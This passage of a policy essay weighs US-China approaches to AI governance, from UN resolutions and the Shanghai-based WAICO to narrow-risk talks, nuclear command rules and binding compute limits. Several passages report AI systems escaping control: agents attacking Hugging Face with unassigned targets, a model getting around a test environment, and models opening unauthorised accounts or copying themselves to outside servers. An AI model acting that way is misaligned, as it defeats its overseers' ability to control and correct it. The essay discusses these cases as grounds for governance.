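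The Beijing law professor Xiao Junyong (2026) writes in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* that "development and security are not at odds", because sound regulation earns the public's trust and so helps the industry grow. This is probably true of most products, since hospitals and banks will not buy systems they distrust. The harder case is a laboratory that must either delay a powerful model or release it before its engineers understand it, because equal emphasis on both goals gives neither the laboratory nor its government a way to choose.

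The pairing helps explain why Beijing reacted so badly to Amodei's essay in September, which called for both a slowdown and continued chip controls. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, argues that Washington wants global rules that would permanently disadvantage other nations. He has a point, since a rule that stopped everyone at today's level would preserve today's ranking. But the same objection would apply to almost any limit adopted before China catches up, including one that protected China from an American accident.

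### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, counts both as steps towards a global framework.

The United States proposed the first resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March. It called on governments to develop rules and safeguards, and to avoid AI systems that "are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". It also called for help for developing countries. It encouraged ways for users and outside researchers to report flaws and incidents, but did not ask governments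 to warn each other.

China's resolution passed on 1 July, again without a vote, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It was about capacity-building, which means acquiring the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI. It called for richer countries to help poorer ones do this, and for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Beijing can cite that phrase against export controls, although the resolution does not mention them.

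The two texts differ in emphasis. The American text gave priority to the safety of AI systems and the rights of the people they affect, and the Chinese text to access for states. Each government could support the other's resolution because both are non-binding, leave out military AI, and place no restrictions on frontier laboratories. Their adoption without a vote therefore shows that agreement at the UN was easy to reach in 2024 when it required very little commitment. Since then the American government has turned against UN governance of AI, while China still campaigns for it.

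### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li's 2025 proposal became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "international cooperation and global governance". Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

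The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China was the first to ratify, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun later put the number of founding members at 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Business Times notes that no G7 country or EU member signed at the founding, so China appears to be the only leading developer of frontier AI in the organisation.

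The RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO sets no conditions on its members' political systems or values, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, Iranian delegates asked for a department of AI ethics and for affordable access to computing power and models. They also condemned American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran.

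If common rules belong at the United Nations, China's decision to found a separate body, WAICO, in Shanghai needs explaining. Chinese officials present it as support for the UN, and Guterres's attendance suggests he did not see it as a threat. But UN agencies already work on AI standards and training, and China will have more influence than other members because it provides the building, many of the courses and much of the open software. The American administration hopes to gain the same kind of influence by exporting its own systems. WAICO may well help its poorer members while making them more dependent on Chinese technology.

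The Initiative's objection to "exclusive groups" fits Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, better than it fits WAICO. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the Pax Silica declaration calls for reducing dependence on others through "diversified and trusted supply chains", and the word "trusted" implies that some countries stay outside. China has invited the European Union to join WAICO, as Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reports, although the European Commission signed up to Pax Silica.

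In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also invited the United States to join Waico. He wrote in the *People's Daily* that the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. He can hardly have expected Washington to accept, and Beijing conceded nothing by making the offer.

### Whether non-interference leaves a duty to warn

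The Initiative contains no clause on reporting accidents. Its closest provisions call for countries to "enhance information exchange" and to carry out "risk assessments and policy communication". A government could do both without disclosing that a model had escaped from a laboratory on its territory. The 2025 plan comes closer because it calls for sharing information about AI threats and building emergency response, but it does not specify which events governments must report, to whom, or how quickly.

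Non-interference does not rule out a duty to warn other states. The principle stops outsiders from forcing their way in, but a government that promises to give warnings is exercising its sovereignty, as China did when it joined the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's duty to warn followed partly from its control of its own waters. Xi objects to placing one country's security above that of others. He directs this argument at American restrictions, but it also supports a duty to warn, since a government that hid an escaped model would be putting its own security first.

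Chinese law restricts who can be told about software flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and anyone who finds an unpublished flaw has been forbidden to share it with foreigners other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a serious weakness in widely used software, the laboratory's engineers could tell the maker and their own government, but not the American hospitals that run the software. Beijing could correctly reply that early disclosure helps attackers and that American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret. Both facts make a channel between the two governments more necessary.

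China accepted such a channel in September. Guo said afterwards that the dialogue with Washington was based on mutual respect and reciprocity, and that the UN should have the central role in a fairer system of governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Reciprocity is a weaker basis for warnings than the no-harm rule, which binds each state whatever the other does, because it would make a Chinese warning depend on American warnings.

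### Chinese controls and the charge of monopoly

China's controls on its own AI companies fit the doctrine, under which a state's right to choose its own rules includes the right to choose strict ones, even those that foreign critics may call censorship. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment.

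China's export limits fit this view less well. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing began requiring a licence to export the technology behind personalised recommendations. It went much further in October 2025 with limits on rare earths. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these metals. The Commerce Ministry announced that some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need a Chinese licence, and that it would review case by case any sale for use in the most advanced chips or in AI with military potential.

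With its October rules, China claimed the power to decide what a factory in one foreign country may sell to a customer in another, a method Beijing condemns when Washington uses it. China suspended the rules a month later under the trade truce. Chinese officials had defended them as lawful licensing and pointed out that the United States had tightened its own controls only weeks before. Retaliation may be a reasonable exception to a rule against coercion, but the Initiative contains no such exception, and smaller countries that buy from China have no assurance that Beijing will use it only against Washington.

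Chinese officials also point to open models. China has "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models", according to a statement in the state-run China Daily. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, and users in other countries can keep a model they have downloaded whatever Beijing later decides. But the companies or the Chinese government can still choose not to publish the next version.

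ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing accuses Washington of wanting to suppress Chinese companies in order to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". American officials have helped Beijing make this accusation by talking of "global dominance" themselves.

The charge of monopoly is weak as a description of the market, because several American companies compete at the frontier and Chinese models have customers in the United States. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that technology controls "have not effectively restricted the proliferation of AI" and may weaken the countries that impose them. According to InfoCom, the American chipmaker Nvidia reported that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of customers and developers, which gives the argument some support. Washington may still be seeking a monopoly,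 but if these accounts are right, its controls are not an effective way to get one.

### Whether all states need to agree

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue for a UN-centred system because single countries struggle to constrain a technology that crosses borders, "yet no nation can remain unaffected". Their argument is persuasive about misuse, because a criminal group can run an open model from any country with electricity and a data centre, and will prefer one where the police do not look for such crimes. Any country outside the system's rules is therefore a possible refuge.

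Most frontier AI training takes place in the United States and China. Other UN members cannot stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, and they know little about it that the US and Chinese governments don't already know. Under the "consensus-based decision-making" that Beijing favours, any of them could still hold up a rule on such training.

The United Nations has moved slowly so far. The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create an independent scientific panel on AI and settled the panel's terms in August 2025. The panel's first, preliminary findings, the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), came out in July 2026, almost two years after the decision to create it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that same month. The panel's task is to assess evidence, and it has no power to make rules.

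Talks between two governments are not always faster, since Washington and Beijing took more than a year over the single sentence on nuclear weapons. Experts from only 20 countries drafted the 2015 norm on computer networks, and the General Assembly then called on every member to follow it. A similar sequence for frontier AI would let the United States and China, the two countries that can act, begin without waiting for others. It would then bring in other countries before they become the easiest places to misuse American and Chinese systems. Beijing's statements leave room for this, since Guo welcomed the talks with Washington in the same answer in which he asked for a central role for the UN.

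## The view that rivals should agree on a few narrow dangers

Many researchers and former officials in both countries think the United States and China can keep competing over AI while jointly handling a short list of dangers. They do not ask Washington to give up its lead or Beijing to stop objecting to it, and they would not wait for the rest of the United Nations. Sullivan, who worked to keep the American lead as national security adviser, argues that diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls on both governments to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities".

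The idea also has support in institutions close to the Chinese state. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects proposals made around the May summit by researchers at Tsinghua University, Fudan University and CICIR, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. None of these proposals is official policy, according to the paper.

### Dangers from which neither side gains

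Advocates of narrow agreements start with dangers that benefit neither government, such as a terrorist group designing a new virus or a false alarm starting a war. Cyberattacks are a mixed case because both governments employ hackers and neither will promise to stop, but neither wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, therefore narrows the subject by suggesting that the two governments name categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable.

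Agreement is also easier when both sides can recognise the danger. In *超越二元论*, Qi Haotian (2025) classifies relations between countries on AI by how high a risk is and how easy it is to identify. Technical faults are usually easy to identify, while harms that come from complex interactions, or that build up slowly and indirectly, are not. Qi adds that two parties who rate the same risk differently will differ in their willingness to cooperate. A short list of agreed dangers will therefore tend to contain problems that engineers can test for.

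MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, want officials to exchange testing methods and safety techniques without bargaining over them. The governments would not exchange secrets or adopt a common law. Under this "parallel" approach, a term MacCarthy and Schonander borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, each government would adopt safety measures because it wanted them, regardless of what the other did. This answers much of the objection that nobody can verify a Chinese promise, since the United States would have given up nothing in return for one. But either government could drop a measure whenever it liked without breaking its word.

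Finally, the talks would be kept separate from trade and chips. If Washington offered chip licences in return for safety measures, Beijing would have a reason to withhold measures it would otherwise have taken in its own interest. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose such trades. They also oppose using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, because they consider that the purpose of export controls. Officials have not kept the subjects separate so far, since they held the first AI exchange of 2026 during trade negotiations.

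### How far the proposals go

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most limited proposal. Their initial list covers AI that helps people mount cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and unreliable systems whose mistakes could catastrophically damage infrastructure. They don't want a treaty or even shared norms, and would postpone red lines until the two sides have built some trust. They contrast this with two more ambitious American proposals. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter chip controls, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

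MacCarthy and Schonander also want both sides to send senior officials together with specialists to the talks. At Geneva in 2024, they write, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Treasury Secretary now leads for Washington, so the Americans could cause the same mismatch.

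Sullivan wants sustained, senior-level diplomacy and sees the talks as the start of an effort as ambitious as nuclear arms control. He gives five reasons why it will be harder than nuclear arms control was. Inspectors can count warheads but not algorithms. The line between civilian and military use is less clear. The threats come from terrorists and misaligned systems as well as states. In the United States, competing private companies build the technology. Experts disagree widely about how capable it will become, and how soon. He concludes that the work should start at once, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that arms control should be the goal.

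In her September article, Xiao Qian divides the dangers into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as harm to children and lost jobs. She expects the clearest early progress on misuse. For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group and emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. She thinks systemic risks may be politically the easiest. But most of them are not shared risks in the strict sense, because an American child is no less safe if China protects its own children badly. Talks on them could create goodwill without reducing any danger that crosses the border.

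In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, sets out three principles for US-China talks on AI: reciprocity, boundaries and openness. Reciprocity means that neither country writes the standards while the other submits to inspection. China could discuss test methods and incident reporting, but would not accept American test results as an international standard, or "intrusive audits" of its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data. Boundaries limit the talks to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, and prevent governments from using security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange. Openness means that the United Nations, BRICS and developing countries should also take part in governing AI.

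It is hard to keep the list short if the talks are open, because each new participant will want to add something. On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander would not discuss chips or Chinese access to American models, while Cai would not allow safety to become a reason for restricting open models. Each side's experts protect what their own country values most, but both lists would still allow discussion of test methods, urgent warnings and the risk of cyberattacks.

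The two most detailed Chinese proposals differ on red lines. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers mutually acceptable red lines crucial, at least for nuclear systems. Liu Chong, who directs a centre on technology and strategy at CICIR, thinks AI changes too fast for fixed lines. He prefers responses that become stricter as the danger grows, according to 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that draws on the South China Morning Post. Under this approach, a model's attempt to open an unauthorised account might warrant closer monitoring, while copying itself to outside servers might warrant a halt to its training.

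Graded responses need a common vocabulary, and Liu Chong's main proposal is to create one. He wants the two countries to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to copy the other's industrial policy or reveal its model parameters. CISS and Brookings have already started on the vocabulary in unofficial talks. They have held 14 rounds since October 2019, and each has published three studies of AI terms, according to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Liu Chong's plan is less even-handed on disclosure. He wants American companies to disclose first because, he says, many of their leading models are closed.

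### Human control of nuclear weapons in three strengths

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is the best-developed example of a narrow agreement, and the two governments could strengthen it in stages. It now declares, in effect, that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A stronger version would prohibit AI systems from ordering a nuclear launch, changing a target without human approval, or warning leaders of an attack unless a human has checked the sensor data. A third version would also require each side to tell the other at once if an AI system connected to its nuclear forces fails in a way that could look like an attack.

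The declaration barely limits either country's sovereignty. Each government keeps its weapons, its secrets and the freedom to design its own command system. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce a policy that each already favoured.

A declaration can still be useful, because an officer who opposes handing more decisions to machines can cite it and other countries can join it. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. But the declaration doesn't cover AI in the systems that inform the decision. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that AI in American forces could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike or escalate a crisis. They also urge China to greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces, which could create the same danger from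 the other side.

An incident at sea shows how an AI error can affect a human decision. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, cites a September CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence report wrongly placed nuclear material on it. Just before they acted, an officer checked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The incident did not involve a nuclear launch, but humans were in charge throughout, so a rule that only required a human decision would not have prevented the mistake.

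The list of forbidden functions would limit sovereignty more, because each government would give up some choices about how to run its most important weapons. Each would also have to reveal something about its command system to negotiate a useful list. Sun suggests breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and looking for the risk in each. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and thinks AI may have benefits there. A list of forbidden functions would still allow beneficial uses. For example, AI could help analysts spot a false alarm while a human remained responsible for any warning sent to leaders.

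The list would improve safety considerably, because engineers could use it to decide what to build and officers could use it to refuse an order. But the error about the merchant ship began in an ordinary intelligence report, and a list confined to nuclear command would not cover a similar error about a rival's missiles. Negotiators would have to extend the list to the intelligence used in nuclear decisions, where both countries will probably want to use AI most.

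A duty to report failures would, on its own, leave the US and China free to automate their weapons, but it would require them to admit faults in their most secret forces, perhaps during a crisis. Washington and Moscow accepted a similar duty in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that American and Chinese leaders should learn quickly of any AI incident affecting nuclear command.

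Xiao Qian warns that a government under pressure may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack. A rival would be more likely to wait if it received a report of the failure. The report would not prevent the failure, and it would come too late if the operators were slow to notice the problem. It could be short, because the rival needs to know that a movement of missiles was a mistake and that officers are stopping it, but not which software failed.

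The list and the duty to report would work best together, because the list would help define which failures a government must report. By this measure, the Shenzhen understanding is still only a declaration. The two governments could use the incident channel to report failures in nuclear systems if they agreed that such failures count as incidents.

### The danger of false comfort

Critics object that narrow agreements can make governments feel safer while the main danger grows. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made a version of this argument before the September talks. Washington had reportedly suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to police themselves and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center called self-policing insufficient after that summer's escapes by AI agents,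 and wanted the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development. In its view, researchers mostly lack time to learn how to control new systems. Exchanging test methods may help them work more efficiently, but it doesn't give them more time.

Advocates add to the problem by choosing only dangers from which nobody profits. A company that trains a more powerful model gains money and influence until the model escapes its control, and its government gains too, so the list can leave out the training race itself. MacCarthy and Schonander mention techniques for keeping models in safe environments, but they postpone any restriction on release. Sun and Cai name loss of control as a subject for talks, but neither proposes to slow anything down.

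Public statements can also make an agreement sound larger than it is. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". But China's record of the meeting gave little detail. A legislator who heard only Trump's remark might reasonably conclude that the two governments had the problem under control.

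Advocates can reply that a larger agreement is not available, and that refusing a small one would not make a larger one more likely. VOA reports that McGuire, who would like a larger agreement, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying China would not join it.

The first steps the critics propose are also fairly modest. The Center for American Progress asked for an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing development, a declaration that both sides should publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The summit produced the emergency line and a date for more talks. The main dispute is therefore about where the talks should lead, and the Center wants the two governments to say now that slowing AI development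 is a possibility.

There is little evidence so far that small steps build trust for larger ones. After Lima, official AI talks lapsed for about a year and a half. Sullivan notes that nuclear arms control took years to devise, and there may not be that much time for AI. Liu Chong's graded responses are a better answer because they would include a point at which training slows or stops. The two governments could agree on that point without stopping anything today, but the agreement would be hard to keep once a laboratory reached that point with a valuable model half trained.

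### When the same model is both weapon and hazard

A second objection to separating safety from competition is that some models matter for both. Sullivan himself concedes that the same model can advance science and help to kill people. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and withheld it from the public. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems, and the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. By July the US government was limiting the more capable version, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

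Keeping Mythos from China protects American networks from Chinese hackers but also denies Chinese engineers a tool for protecting their own networks. Any rule about who may use Mythos would affect both safety and the balance of power.

A Chinese model raises the same difficulty for Washington. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, came close enough to the best American models to shock Silicon Valley, Xiao Qian writes, and Bessent then floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. In August the model got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. That is a sound reason to worry about its safety, but if an American official raised it, Beijing would probably notice that the official was also criticising a successful competitor.

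Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that American leaders think AI is risky, but that their first concern about China is technological competition. Xiao Qian sees contradictions on both sides, with Washington wanting to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and Beijing asking for substantive talks without publishing a clear agenda.

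MacCarthy and Schonander leave out the hardest cases. They would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda because, in Triolo's words, it is "politically radioactive". They would discuss how to make open models safer, but would not press China to stop publishing them. This would probably keep the talks going, but the talks would not address who may have the most dangerous systems.

The separation has survived one test. Xiao Qian had advised both governments against imposing new restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington tightened its chip rules just before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and by Bessent's account they still reached their understanding. But the understanding required little of either side, so it is weak evidence that a more demanding agreement would survive a dispute over chips.

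A more promising approach is to cooperate on particular software flaws rather than on the AI models themselves. In September, researchers at Calif, a small security company in California, used AI tools to build an attack on WeChat, the Chinese app that more than a billion people use for messages, payments and business. The attack took over an account within seconds, and the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, whose engineers quickly fixed the problem, according to Thorbecke in *AI armageddon looks different from China*. Tencent needed only the details of the flaw, so Calif did not have to hand over the AI that had helped exploit it. The two private companies could cooperate because both wanted the flaw fixed, whereas an intelligence agency already using it to read messages would have wanted Calif to keep it secret.

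## The view that the danger calls for binding limits on all states

Some researchers expect that nobody could recall or repair a sufficiently capable AI system that had escaped its makers' control. They conclude that governments should bind themselves not to build such a system until they know how to control it. The limit would apply to every state, starting with the United States and China, and would be enforced by inspections and penalties. Neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed this view.

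### Harm without borders or remedy

A government that takes a risk at home mostly endangers its own people, and if the damage spreads, it can stop and pay compensation, as Canada did after fumes from the Trail smelter drifted into the United States. Compensation would not be possible after a permanent loss of control over an AI system, which would harm people in countries that had no say in building it and might leave no court to award damages. If a single accident could be irreversible, the reasonable care that the no-harm rule requires arguably includes not building the system at all.

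The fullest version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use "superintelligence" more narrowly than Trump does, to mean an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. They argue that training sets a model's billions of numbers automatically, and that nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or say which training run will produce a dangerous model. They conclude that governments have to stop well short of the danger. Even a 10 percent chance of extinction, which many experts consider realistic, would be far more than regulators accept from nuclear power.

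The weakest step in the argument is the one from today's failures to extinction. In the Hugging Face attack, agents pursued targets that nobody had given them, but no one was hurt and the economic damage was small. The attack shows that a leading developer can temporarily lose control of its systems, but not how likely a permanent loss is. Aditya Sinha, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), objects that a large enough harm would justify any pause, and that the people who want the pause are the ones estimating the harm. This is a good reason to seek independent estimates, but it does not show that the danger is small.

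If the danger is real, a single exempt country could bring it about. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They would therefore give no state an unconditional right to build advanced AI.

### Whether accepting a limit gives up sovereignty

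Supporters of limits say that accepting a binding limit is a use of sovereignty, and international judges have agreed since the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. Germany had refused to let a steamship carrying munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. Germany argued that the treaty could not take away its sovereign right to remain neutral. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany and called the right to enter into international engagements "an attribute of State sovereignty". But the Allies had imposed the treaty on a defeated Germany, and many Germans still regarded it as a surrender.

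The objection that Kratsios and Trump make to any global control of AI is stronger against some limits than others. A government that signs a fixed ceiling has made the decision itself, but it gives part of that decision away if an international official can later lower the ceiling. In urgent cases, Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body tighten the limits at once, for up to thirty days, before member governments had to approve the change. An American or Chinese laboratory might therefore have to stop work for a month on a foreign official's order.

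### The draft agreement of November 2025

The draft would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but the limit for training them further would be 10²³ FLOP.

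These limits are low. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. That is twenty times the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would require owners to report their chips, and would use intelligence agencies, police, sales records and electricity consumption to find hidden ones. They would also track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.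 Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips.

Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to reach the ceiling, so a small unmonitored cluster poses little danger at first. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After four years at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in under three weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general AI. Inspectors would interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers. This is probably the draft's most intrusive part, since questioning scientists about unpublished ideas reveals much more about a country than counting its chips.

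An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. The council would also approve inspections of suspected sites, called challenge inspections. The wording of the article on the council would apparently let either country block an inspection of its own laboratories, although the other could still use satellites and spies.

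Any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said it was for. The response would begin with a dispute-settlement procedure, followed by diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include sabotage or force.

Members would deny chips to countries outside the agreement and could act against them. This is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, because two governments would have all the votes and a country that had signed nothing could be attacked for doing something it had never agreed not to do. Supporters cannot appeal to that country's consent, so they have to argue from the danger itself that no state has a right to risk everyone else's survival.

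Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and many benefits of AI, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also accept that authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power much more. Equal ceilings would still leave the two countries unequal, because both could keep running their existing models and the one with more chips could run more copies.

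Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to accept such terms. The United States and China would therefore take on obligations in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more demanding ones as political support grew. The incident channel could count as a first measure, although it provides no information about chips. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes the later stages harder, because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to control how people run it, which requires more intrusive checks than a limit on training.

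### Amodei's slower pace and Beijing's reply

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for less. He wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, which he says does not mean halting training. One reason is that AI now helps build its successors, which could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The other is the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

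Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express reports that the China step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the upper levels is a "speed limit" on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers. Sinha objects that satellites could count launchers, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

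Amodei called agreement on a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was calling a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed legislating speed limits instead.

He also wants China to stay behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would keep the chip controls, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and act against the copying of American models. He told the interview publication ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the two countries were level at every stage, both would find it rational to keep pushing ahead, whereas a country with a clear lead would have time to be careful. His company would gain commercially from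 some of these measures, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but does not refute it.

Beijing responded within two days. The Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, and Global Times objected to the essay's "containment provisions", according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times accusing Amodei of wanting to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". None of these replies addressed his reasons for slowing down. The day after the ministry spoke, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should strengthen their dialogue on AI. Beijing seems to have objected to the essay's terms without ruling out discussion of the subject.

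Sinha draws on a mathematical model of a two-country race from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's outcomes depend on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure each country is that the prize exists. In one outcome, both countries would prefer to pause but fear betrayal. In another, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. Sinha argues that Amodei assumes the second outcome and tries to prevent the sprint by cutting off chips. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. The model is too simple to be conclusive, and a severe enough chip shortage might slow any sprint, but chip controls do nothing to persuade Beijing that its own laboratories are dangerous.

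### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have tried once before to put a dangerous new technology under international authority while only one country, in that case the United States, had mastered it. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. The commission consisted of Canada and the eleven members of the Security Council.

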